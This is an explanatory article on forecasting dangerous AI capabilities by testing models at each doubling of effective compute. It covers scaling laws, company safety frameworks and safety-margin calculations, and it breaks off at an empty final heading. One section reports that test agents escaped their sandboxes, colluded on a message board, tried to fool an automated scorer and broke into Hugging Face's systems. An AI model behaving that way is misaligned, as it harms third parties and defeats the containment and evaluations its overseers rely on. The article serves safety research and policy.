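# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities by testing at lower compute and extrapolating in doublings

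## Why developers test weaker models to learn about stronger ones

Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities by doublings means testing weaker models to estimate what a stronger one will be able to do. A developer tests a smaller relative of the model it wants to build, or a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training). It repeats the tests each time the computing power used to train the model doubles, and projects the results forward. The name is not an established term for the practice. The clearest institutional example is a rule in OpenAI's December 2023 safety framework, under which the company tests at every twofold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods).

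Most of the models in question are large language models, which consist of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train such a model by having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that this takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates roughly six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, training Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher.

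Test-time compute is the compute a trained model uses while working on a task, and evaluators measure it in tokens, money or attempts. The same model can do more or less depending on how much it is allowed to use. When OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability in July 2026, it wanted to find the most they could do, so it tried a range of limits on their written reasoning, some far higher than its customers can get.

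A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks without human direction. A capability threshold is the level at which a developer has said it must have stronger safeguards. Companies set these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, documents that describe which capabilities a company watches for, how it tests for them and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Many companies have published frameworks voluntarily, but few jurisdictions have begun to put such duties into law, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international expert report.

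### What scaling laws predict

The hope that a weak model can tell a developer something about a strong one rests largely on scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to the compute, data or size that went into it. The best-established ones concern prediction error, which researchers call loss. If a model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log p, and researchers average this over a large text. In the basic form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, loss depends on compute C as

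L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are positive numbers that researchers fit to the results of real training runs. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor falls along a straight line, which makes it tempting to extend the line with a ruler.

Kaplan and colleagues found such lines over more than six orders of magnitude. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, fitted a version without the floor, and got an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. Each doubling of compute therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), a cut of about 3.4%, and halving the loss would take twenty doublings, or about a millionfold increase in compute. They knew that the line had to bend somewhere, since nobody can predict human language perfectly. They calculated that two of their formulas would begin to contradict each other at about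 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, a range that includes Gopher's compute budget.

The first serious correction came sooner, and it concerned how to spend the compute. Given ten times more of it, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They fitted the loss as

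L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with N for parameters, D for training tokens and E for the floor. To check the result they built Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5% where Gopher had scored 60%. So two models with equal training compute can differ noticeably in ability, and a forecaster who counts only FLOP will miss the difference.

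The reason for the earlier mistake matters to anyone who forecasts from partial training. Developers normally make smaller corrections to a model as training goes on, following a schedule set for the planned length of the run. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all its models, regardless of how much text it was studying. A reading taken partway through a long schedule is worse than the final result of a run planned to end at that point, so the team underestimated what models could do with less text. Hoffmann and colleagues added that many of the earlier models were very small, and that the trend curves slightly at larger sizes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a less precise version of the same explanation, attributing the mistake to extrapolation from early training that had not converged. The schedule explanation is more useful because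 it identifies what a tester has to hold constant. A checkpoint at half the compute is not equivalent to a finished model trained with half the compute, because the checkpoint's schedule was set for a longer run.

When developers hold the training method constant, they can project results across many doublings of compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, about thirteen doublings below. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results from it, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

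### Why falling error does not say which abilities appear

Developers care about particular dangerous abilities rather than low average loss itself, and the link between the two is weak. Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem in 2020 and compared it to economics, where steady growth in the whole economy doesn't reveal which technologies are behind it.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is mainly about the mismatch between smooth improvement in loss and sudden jumps in specific abilities. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%, while loss fell smoothly as the models grew. Loss is an average over all the text, and sums are a tiny part of it, so a model can get much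 better at addition while its loss barely changes. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or partly an effect of how testers score the answers. Ganguli and colleagues inferred that experiments on small models may not show the harms that larger ones can cause, which is a problem for safety testing.

OpenAI has had some success predicting capabilities from weaker models. Besides GPT-4's loss, it predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a set called HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It registered the predictions before training ended. They were very accurate for one group of problems and nearly as good for most of the others, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. But OpenAI had set aside the 15 hardest problems, and it fitted the trend only to problems that every smaller model could solve at least once in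 a large number of tries. Forecasters of dangerous capabilities often face the case OpenAI excluded, where the weak models fail every time and there is no trend to fit.

Later assessments were cautious too. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) starts from the gap between predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that researchers could partly predict average scores across many tasks, but that it was unclear whether they could reliably predict far in advance when a specific ability would appear. Average scores are therefore easier to forecast, but less useful to a developer worried about a single ability.

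### When testing the finished model is too late

A developer could avoid these difficulties by finishing the model and testing it thoroughly before deciding whether to release it, but the model could cause harm between the end of training and that decision in at least three ways. Someone could steal the parameters and have a working model, whatever the tests later show. The company's staff could use the model internally, perhaps for months, without ever planning to release it. The model could also do harm during testing, because evaluators have to give it tools and remove some safeguards to see its full ability.

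The last of these happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. The models ran as agents, which could take actions on a computer over many steps, inside sandboxes designed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' true capabilities. Starting on July 8, agents got around the controls and reached the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By OpenAI's account, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of the company's servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20, a week after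 it ended.

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate at the company for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. OpenAI described the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. METR based this conclusion on the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, but the investigators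 had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they called often unreliable, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

The test was meant to find out what safeguards the models needed, and an attack on a third party revealed the answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". A rule that required testing only before public release would not have covered the research model.

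It is less clear that a forecast based on training compute would have caught the problem. OpenAI described the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the research model was responsible for most of the attack, and OpenAI had trained it specifically to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. If comparable scale means comparable training compute, a forecast based on FLOP would have predicted similar abilities for the two models. Test-time compute also mattered, because agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. By sharing discoveries there, the agents pooled the compute of separate test runs, which OpenAI thinks let them do far more than any one of them could have done alone. Testing single agents with a fixed compute allowance would have underestimated what the group could do.

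There were earlier signs. In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its researchers later found in the records that the research model had increasingly probed systems outside its task during one training run. This measures how often a model misbehaves rather than what it is able to do, but it suggests that measurements during training can provide a warning if someone makes them at the time.

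### The method in four steps

Forecasting by doublings is meant to provide such readings early and on a regular schedule, but each step depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

1. The developer tests a model at low compute. Since a weak model may score zero on the dangerous task, testers often add a precursor capability, an easier ability that they expect to appear first. They have to assume that the weak model develops along the same path as the strong one, and that the test brings out everything it can do. Getting a model to show its full ability, through prompting, tools or further training, is called elicitation, and poor elicitation makes every later step too optimistic.

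2. The developer repeats the test at each doubling. For a run planned at 10²⁶ FLOP, that could mean tests at a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter and half of the total. Doublings suit power laws, because each one shrinks the error above the floor by the same proportion. The assumptions are that no model goes from harmless to dangerous between two tests, and that the developer has counted the doublings correctly, which gets difficult when training methods improve along with the compute.

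3. The developer fits a trend to the results and extends it by one or more doublings, on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape beyond the last measured point. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats even the well-tested laws for loss as local descriptions, because the slope can change from one range or training setup to another. Curves for specific abilities have much less data behind them.

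4. The developer compares the projection with the capability threshold. If the projected score crosses the threshold before the next test is due, the developer strengthens its safeguards first, or stops. Here the assumption is that the test score tracks real danger, and CADE lists it among the report's concerns that tests before deployment do not always predict how a model behaves in real use. The warning also has to come early enough for the safeguards to be ready. Developers provide for that with a safety margin, a factor of compute between the point where a warning test triggers and the point where they expect the danger itself.

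## Testing at every doubling: the rule, its variants and the safety margin

How much warning the method gives depends on how often a developer tests and how far below the dangerous level of capability its warning tests trigger. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a different testing interval, and all three have since moved away from those intervals.

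### OpenAI's rule of December 2023

The shortest interval is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI promised to test its models before, during and after training, "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". At a minimum, it would test after any increase of more than 2x in effective compute and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. The breakthrough clause covers the case where researchers find a better training method before anyone has worked out how much extra compute it is equivalent to. In a public summary, quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI shortened this to a test at every 2x increase during training runs.

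OpenAI planned to test several versions of each model. It would start with the base model, which comes out of the main training run before it learns to behave as an assistant, and write prompts to get the best performance out of it. It would also fine-tune copies (train them further on a narrow task) for the misuse it was worried about, without any safety measures. These tests were meant to measure the "worst known case". OpenAI would then repeat them on the version with safety measures. It would use the results without safeguards to decide how strongly to protect the model against theft, and the results with safeguards to decide whether it could release the model or go on developing it.

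Both results went onto a scorecard with four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy, the model's ability to act on its own. Each area had four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards on, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or below. One way for a model to reach critical on autonomy was to be able to find and confirm a 2x improvement in compute efficiency without human help. Such a model could double effective compute by itself, which would trigger the next round of tests.

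OpenAI's rules applied both when a model reached a risk level and when the company forecast that it would. If OpenAI expected a model to reach high risk, as measured before safeguards were applied, it had to strengthen its security by the time the model got there. OpenAI said it needed the lead time because strengthening security is slow.

OpenAI illustrated this with a hypothetical case. Its staff discover a much more effective way of prompting models, redo their scaling estimates, and project that a new model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, when its training ends. The company then stops training that model until it has safeguards that would bring the risk back to high. It stops only because the better prompting method changed the forecast. The compute has not changed, and nobody has measured a critical ability.

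However, OpenAI did not explain how its staff should make such a projection. It gave no formula, confidence level, or limit on how many doublings ahead they could project. It promised research on scaling trends for dangerous capabilities and described its risk levels as speculative. It also gave no safety margin. A 2x interval limits how much effective compute can grow between two tests, but it does not show how close to danger a model will be when a test first triggers.

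### Wider intervals with a stated margin

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its policy three months before OpenAI, and it did state a margin. Anthropic (2023) committed to testing after every 4x jump in effective compute, including during a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools made without a new training run. It designed its tests to trigger at a capability level slightly below the one it was worried about, and aimed for a buffer of 6x effective compute between the two levels.

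A developer that means to stop short of a threshold can overshoot it, because models are trained in discrete sizes, serious tests take a long time, and a half-trained model is awkward to test before the fine-tuning that brings out some of its abilities. The buffer guards against this. Anthropic made it larger than the interval between tests so that training could safely continue during testing.

Anthropic also said what it would do if a test triggered. If the security measures for the next level were ready, it would apply them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause and study the model. If the test had been too cautious, triggering more than 6x early, Anthropic would write a new one. If the model had already passed the threshold despite the margin, the company would lock down access to its parameters and decide whether to delete them. Anthropic was less demanding than OpenAI about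 forecasts. It would produce them before each training run to inform its executives and board, but it did not commit to acting on them.

Google DeepMind chose the widest interval in May 2024. It aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its early warning tests were meant to leave an adequate buffer before a model reached a threshold. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported the interval as a sixfold increase in the computing power used for training, which leaves out the adjustment for better methods. A developer that counted only raw compute would test less often than one that followed DeepMind's text.

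*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the buffer at 6x or more. A buffer of exactly 6x would only match the interval between tests, leaving no extra margin.

### How much room a schedule leaves

Suppose a warning test starts to trigger when a model's effective compute reaches W, and the danger appears at g × W. The developer tests each time effective compute has grown by a factor of r. In the worst case, the developer tests just before the model reaches W, sees no warning, and tests again at almost r × W. The test now triggers, but effective compute can grow only by another factor of g/r before the danger appears.

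People also keep finding better ways to get ability out of a model. If the improvements since the previous test are worth a factor e of compute, the danger arrives that much sooner, and the room left in the worst case is

room left = g / (r × e)

The factor e should include only gains that the developer's measure of effective compute misses, because any others would be counted twice. A result below 1 means that the model passed the danger point before the test gave any warning. With a buffer of g = 6, the three published intervals give the following results.

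| Test every | Room left with no elicitation gain (e = 1) | Room left with e = 1.3 | Elicitation gain that uses up all the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 4x | 1.5 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| 6x | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The 4x row shows Anthropic's 2023 policy. The 6x row shows Google DeepMind's policy if its buffer was exactly 6x. OpenAI stated no buffer, so the 2x row only shows what its interval would have achieved with Anthropic's buffer. The value of 1.3 for e is illustrative and fairly modest. It assumes that a few months of better prompts and tools have the same effect as 30% more compute.

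These factors are easier to judge in days. If the chips, their speed and the training method stay the same, training compute grows in proportion to time. Say a model passes the warning point on day 10 of its run. With g = 6, the danger comes on day 60. A developer that tests at every doubling will get its warning by day 20, at least 40 days before the danger. Testing every 4x could delay the warning until day 40, leaving 20 days, and testing every 6x could delay it until day 60, leaving none.

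Testing also takes time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later version, sets a target of about a month for finishing the tests and deciding how to respond to the results. In the example, that is longer than the 20 days the 4x interval leaves, so the developer would have to pause training during testing, test more often, or have a bigger buffer.

There is usually more room left than in the worst case. If the warning point is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the typical room left, before accounting for any elicitation gain, is g divided by the square root of r. This is 4.2 for the 2x interval, 3 for the 4x interval and 2.4 for the 6x interval. But with the 6x interval and an elicitation gain of 1.3, the warning would still come too late about 15% of the time. That is a high failure rate for the harms these companies have in mind, which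 start at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Shorter intervals require more testing. Covering a thousandfold growth in effective compute takes about ten rounds of tests at 2x, five at 4x and four at 6x. Moving from 4x to 2x therefore doubles both the work and the worst-case room, provided each test stays as good as before. If the developer rushes the extra rounds and misses abilities equivalent to a twofold increase in effective compute, the room at 2x is 6/(2 × 2) = 1.5, the same as with careful testing at 4x.

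The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this trade-off as the reason the company lengthened its time interval from three months to six in October 2024. According to the company, the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic has a commercial interest in testing less often, but the problem it describes is plausible, and a rule that specifies only an interval does nothing to prevent it.

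### Finding a warning sign that comes early enough

The formula treats g as known, but in practice g is the hardest number to get. A developer cannot measure it, because it depends on where the danger will appear, which the developer is trying to find out. The developer can instead look for a precursor capability that appears early enough.

Anthropic did this in 2025 for AI research. Its threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which is hard to test directly. So it first tested whether a model could complete a wide range of software tasks of two to eight hours on its own. Until a model could, Anthropic considered the threshold out of reach. After that, it would begin testing for the threshold itself, and it aimed to have stronger security in place or nearly so by then.

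OpenAI has used easier abilities in the same way. In 2023 it described creating a weak new biological or chemical threat as a leading indicator of creating catastrophic ones. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "high" level for AI self-improvement, which a model reaches when it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI treats that level partly as a deadline for making significant progress on the safeguards it will need when AI can improve itself without people.

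METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy text for developers whose models are still below the frontier, relies on simpler warning signs. The developer sets cautious limits on ordinary benchmark scores and adopts stricter measures when a model exceeds them. It also develops scaling laws to forecast how much training compute its models would need to reach those limits. This is more specific than OpenAI's promise to research scaling trends, because the forecast is an amount of compute that the developer can compare with its plans.

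Testing for a precursor works only if the dangerous ability depends on it. If a model could learn to design a weapon without first learning the precursor, failing the test would not show that the model can't design one. Passing is also limited evidence, because a model can have the precursor and still lack the other abilities it needs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, likewise states that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not prove that it has.

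A precursor can also appear too early to justify stronger safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic planned to strengthen its safeguards if a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running, and set the trigger at 50% success on a list of tasks. A year later it decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for such safeguards, and made them a checkpoint for more testing and faster preparation instead. A very large g is safe according to the formula, but it requires developers to add safeguards long before they are needed, and they may respond by changing the rule, as Anthropic did.

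The opposite danger, that a precursor test gives too little warning, is more serious. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) distinguish three possible outcomes of a precursor test. In the first, the precursor appears before the dangerous capability, and a test detects it in time for the developer to act. In the second, the precursor also appears first, but the tests are so far apart that the dangerous capability has arrived by the next one. In the third, the precursor and the dangerous capability arrive together.

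The formula shows why the two failures need different remedies. When tests are too sparse, g is well above 1 but smaller than r × e, and the developer can fix this by testing more often. When warning and danger arrive together, g is close to 1 and more frequent testing barely helps, so the only real remedy is a different precursor that appears earlier. With g = 1.1, a developer that tested at every doubling could pass the danger point by almost a factor of two before it saw a warning. Even with no elicitation gains, it would have to test at every 5% increase in effective compute to keep a safety margin of 5%.

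The developer cannot tell these cases apart in advance, because the test results look the same in all of them up to the last round before the warning. It can measure how far apart the easier and the harder of two harmless abilities appeared in earlier models, and repeat this for other pairs. That would be some evidence about g, but the developer would still have to guess whether the next pair will have the same gap. Barnett and Thiergart conclude more generally that tests can establish that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but cannot establish an upper limit or reliably forecast what future models will do.

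In *Declare and Justify* (2024), the same two researchers propose that regulators handle this by requiring developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, such as that they have thought of all the serious threats, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. Regulators would halt development if the tests showed unacceptable danger or if the developer could not justify its assumptions. Applied to the safety margin, this would require a company to state its value of g and show its evidence.

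Barnett and Thiergart think that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, so the proposal would be severe in practice. Whether to accept it depends mostly on who should bear the consequences of not knowing g. Letting a developer continue until someone demonstrates danger exposes the public to the risk that g is small, while making it stop until it can show that g is large may halt it for a long time over a danger that was never close.

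Companies have adopted a weaker version of the idea. In 2025 Anthropic committed to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic acknowledged that it might therefore apply safeguards for a substantial period before a model was demonstrably close. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Both policies give some protection without anyone having to know g, but each company judges for itself what it can rule out.

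### From compute intervals to calendars and releases

The number for the margin was dropped first, in October 2024, when Anthropic removed the 6x buffer from its policy, saying the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer it needed. It replaced the figure with informal estimates of how further training and research would change a model's results. This was a fair admission about the state of the field, but it also means that the best-known worked example of a safety margin used a number that Anthropic no longer believed it could calculate.

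The 4x interval lasted longer and was still in Anthropic's policy of May 2025. Under that policy, Anthropic would run a comprehensive assessment once a model had 4x the effective compute of the last one assessed, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. It counted those improvements in months because it had no way to measure how much they helped. If a model came out just below a threshold, the executive in charge could limit further training to less than 4x until stronger safeguards were in place. That is sensible, because a wide interval does little harm until a model nears the warning point, which is when shortening it helps most.

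Anthropic then rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in effect from July 8, 2026 has no compute interval. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automated research. The company writes that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

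A calendar has the advantage of catching improvements that nobody has converted into compute, but the amount of progress in six months can change. In explaining another part of the policy, Anthropic uses the example of effective compute growing 9x in a year, and of 81x as double that rate of progress. Six months amounts to a factor of 3 at the first rate and 9 at the second, so with a buffer of 6 the worst-case room falls from 2 to about 0.7. A fixed calendar therefore becomes less safe when progress speeds up, while a compute interval would automatically bring the tests closer together. The 2023 policy used both, so that each caught what the other could miss. A deadline for publishing reports still allows Anthropic to test more often than it reports.

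OpenAI moved to tying its tests to releases, and the sections on testing in its April 2025 version contain no 2x rule. Under that version, OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, as well as agents that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only its own staff will use them. It tests existing models again after major changes. Automated tests come first, followed by slower work with human experts where the company's safety advisers ask for it.

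OpenAI explains the change by saying that the link between compute and ability had weakened. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the change, says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs. If so, a developer that tests only when effective compute doubles could test too late, at least if its count of effective compute misses those advances. This is a good reason to add other triggers for testing, but a much weaker reason to drop the compute trigger, since developers still do large training runs.

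After the change, forecasts also help decide whether OpenAI tests a model during training at all. Under the 2023 rule, tests came at every doubling regardless of expectations, and their results fed into the forecast. Now, if OpenAI's forecasts and threat analysis suggest that a model in development could pose a severe risk before release, the company picks a suitable checkpoint and tests it under the framework. If the forecast is too low, OpenAI may skip the test that would have corrected it.

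OpenAI's governance framework keeps the idea of a margin but gives no figure for it, so it can't be used to set g or r in the formula. It commits OpenAI to including "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and to treating the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Google DeepMind had dropped its sixfold interval by February 2025. In version 2.0 of its framework, the company wrote that it intended to test its most powerful models regularly, and that it might test more often or change the score that raises an alert if faster progress made its buffer inadequate. The latest revision is version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. That version still lists capability levels, with an approach to safeguards and a recommended level of security for each.

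European rules have not restored a numerical interval between tests. Companies can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign it agree to run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, and to describe and justify the points they choose. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or the compute a model uses when it runs, among other things. A company could meet this commitment by testing at every doubling, but it could also choose and defend a much looser schedule.

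These changes directly affect only a few companies, but those companies are influential. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, most of them published after Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The newer wording is probably closer to what developers can do, but outsiders have lost a simple check. Anyone with access to a company's training records could have seen whether it tested at every 2x or 4x increase, but it is much harder to judge whether it tested "regularly" or whether its margins were appropriate.

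### Whether an imperfect schedule is worth having

Although the intervals are uncertain and the margins unknown, the case for testing on a schedule, rather than once and thoroughly before release, is that it limits the damage even when it fails. Anthropic argued in 2023 that regular testing would "limit the amount of overshoot that is possible", a more modest claim than that it would always give a warning in time.

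Suppose a developer's last model was just short of the warning point, and its next one has ten times the effective compute. By the formula, with g = 6 and e = 1.3, a single test at the end would come when the model was already more than a factor of two past the danger point. Tests every 6x would, at worst, find it a factor of 1.3 past that point, while tests at every doubling would give a warning when it was still a factor of 2.3 below. The single test could therefore come too late even if it were much better than each of the more frequent ones.

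Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) reach a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They modelled how evaluators track the danger from AI systems over time, when governments and companies act on estimates that cross a set threshold. In some simulations, the estimates of danger were biased, and in others the evaluators noticed too late that a threshold had been crossed. The researchers trace both problems to uncertainty about how AI abilities develop and to competition between the leading companies, and they show that delays in testing can make policy worse. The simulations illustrate how a delay could arise and why it would matter, but they do not measure how long real delays are.

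The two kinds of failure correspond roughly to two terms in the formula. A long interval r delays detection, and testers underestimate the danger when they fail to bring out an ability, which enters the formula through e. Competition could worsen both, because a company in a hurry has reason to test less often and spend less time on each test.

The defence of an imperfect schedule assumes some gap between warning and danger. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* raises this problem about OpenAI's approach in general, and says the biggest danger is failing to anticipate what is ahead when something discontinuous happens. In that situation, a schedule still limits how far past the danger point a model can get before the next test, but it gives no warning.

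The same commentary raises the concern that a company could treat the requirements as boxes to tick. A schedule makes this easier because each round's result looks like a clearance. With a 4x interval and a 6x buffer, a round without a warning shows at most that compute can grow by a factor of 6 before the model becomes dangerous, and by less if the testers failed to bring out some of its capabilities. That result is a reason to continue to the next test. A developer that relaxed its security because of it would be worse off than one that had never run the test.

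## What counts as a doubling when algorithms and training methods also improve

A rule to test at every doubling works only if the developer can tell when a doubling has happened. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) favours raw training compute as the measure because it is easy to calculate and hard to evade. A developer that trains with less compute will generally get a weaker model, but only if the model's design and training algorithm stay the same. Developers keep changing both, which is the reason for counting effective compute instead.

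### Placing a new model on an old curve

Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by an efficiency gain. If better methods let a developer reach the same ability with a fifth of the compute, the gain is 5, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 5 × 10²⁵.

To measure the gain, the developer trains several models of different sizes with the old recipe, meaning the same algorithms and the same kind of data. It plots their test scores against the logarithm of their compute and fits a line:

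S = k · ln F + b

Here S is the score, F is training compute, k is how steeply the score rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the recipe. The developer then tests the new model, finds the point on the old line with the same score, and reads off the compute:

effective compute = exp((S_new − b_old) / k)

Dividing this by the old model's compute and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives the number of doublings between the two models.

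In October 2024, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement equal to what the old model would have gained from K times the training compute. The company planned to track effective compute during pretraining (the main training run) on a weighted mix of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. It said that how to do this was an open research question and that it might switch to another metric.

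The choice of datasets matters a lot. Suppose a developer collects much better programming data and trains a new model with the same 10²⁵ FLOP as its old one. The developer already knows how many points each doubling of compute added to test scores under the old recipe.

| Test | Old model | New model | Points per doubling, old recipe | Doublings gained | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 56% | 4 | 4 | 16x |
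| Biology | 50% | 54% | 2 | 2 | 4x |
| General knowledge | 60% | 60% | 3 | 0 | 1x |

The multipliers are all correct for the same model. Under a 4x rule, a new round of dangerous-capability tests is two doublings overdue according to the coding result, due now according to the biology result, and not yet needed according to the general knowledge result. Averaging doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on what is averaged. The average number of doublings is 2, or 4x, but averaging the scores first and then reading off the compute gives about 2.2 doublings, or 4.7x. A developer worried about cyberattacks would do better to use the coding result, because either average understates the jump in coding.

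Real models are uneven in the same way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predicted models' scores on individual tests from their overall ability. Some Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse.

The old line may also have to be extended beyond its last measured point, because a new frontier model usually scores higher than any model its developer trained with the old recipe. The developer could check the extension only by using the outdated recipe to train a model at enormous scale, and it has little reason to pay for that.

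### Anthropic's estimate of 35x a year

In 2024 Anthropic put a number on how fast effective compute had been growing, because it needed one for a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the threshold as a "dramatic acceleration", in which the effective compute of the world's most capable model grows as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. The AI governance writer Stein-Perlman quotes the calculation from the March 2025 version of the policy:

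4.2 (more training compute) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (enhancements after training) ≈ 35 per year

Two years of progress in one would then be 35², which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000x.

Growth of 35x a year is about 5.1 doublings. At that pace, a 2x rule would trigger a test about every 71 days, a 4x rule every 142 days and a 6x rule every 184 days. These intervals are based on average growth across the whole industry over several years. A single company's effective compute climbs quickly during a training run and much more slowly between runs, so its tests would come in clusters.

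More training compute accounts for 2.1 of the 5.1 doublings. A developer that counted only raw FLOP would therefore reach a doubling about every 176 days and test less than half as often as one that counted everything. Another 1.6 doublings come from the factor of 3 for enhancements after training, which is the least well supported of the three numbers. Anthropic called it an informal estimate, and Epoch AI points out that the company gave no reasoning for it.

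Anthropic's 4x trigger did not include that factor. The trigger applied to the pretrained model's performance, and a six-month deadline covered later enhancements. The other two factors together give about 12x a year, so a 4x increase takes about 205 days. On Anthropic's figures, the six-month deadline would usually have come before the 4x trigger.

### How far the later estimates diverge

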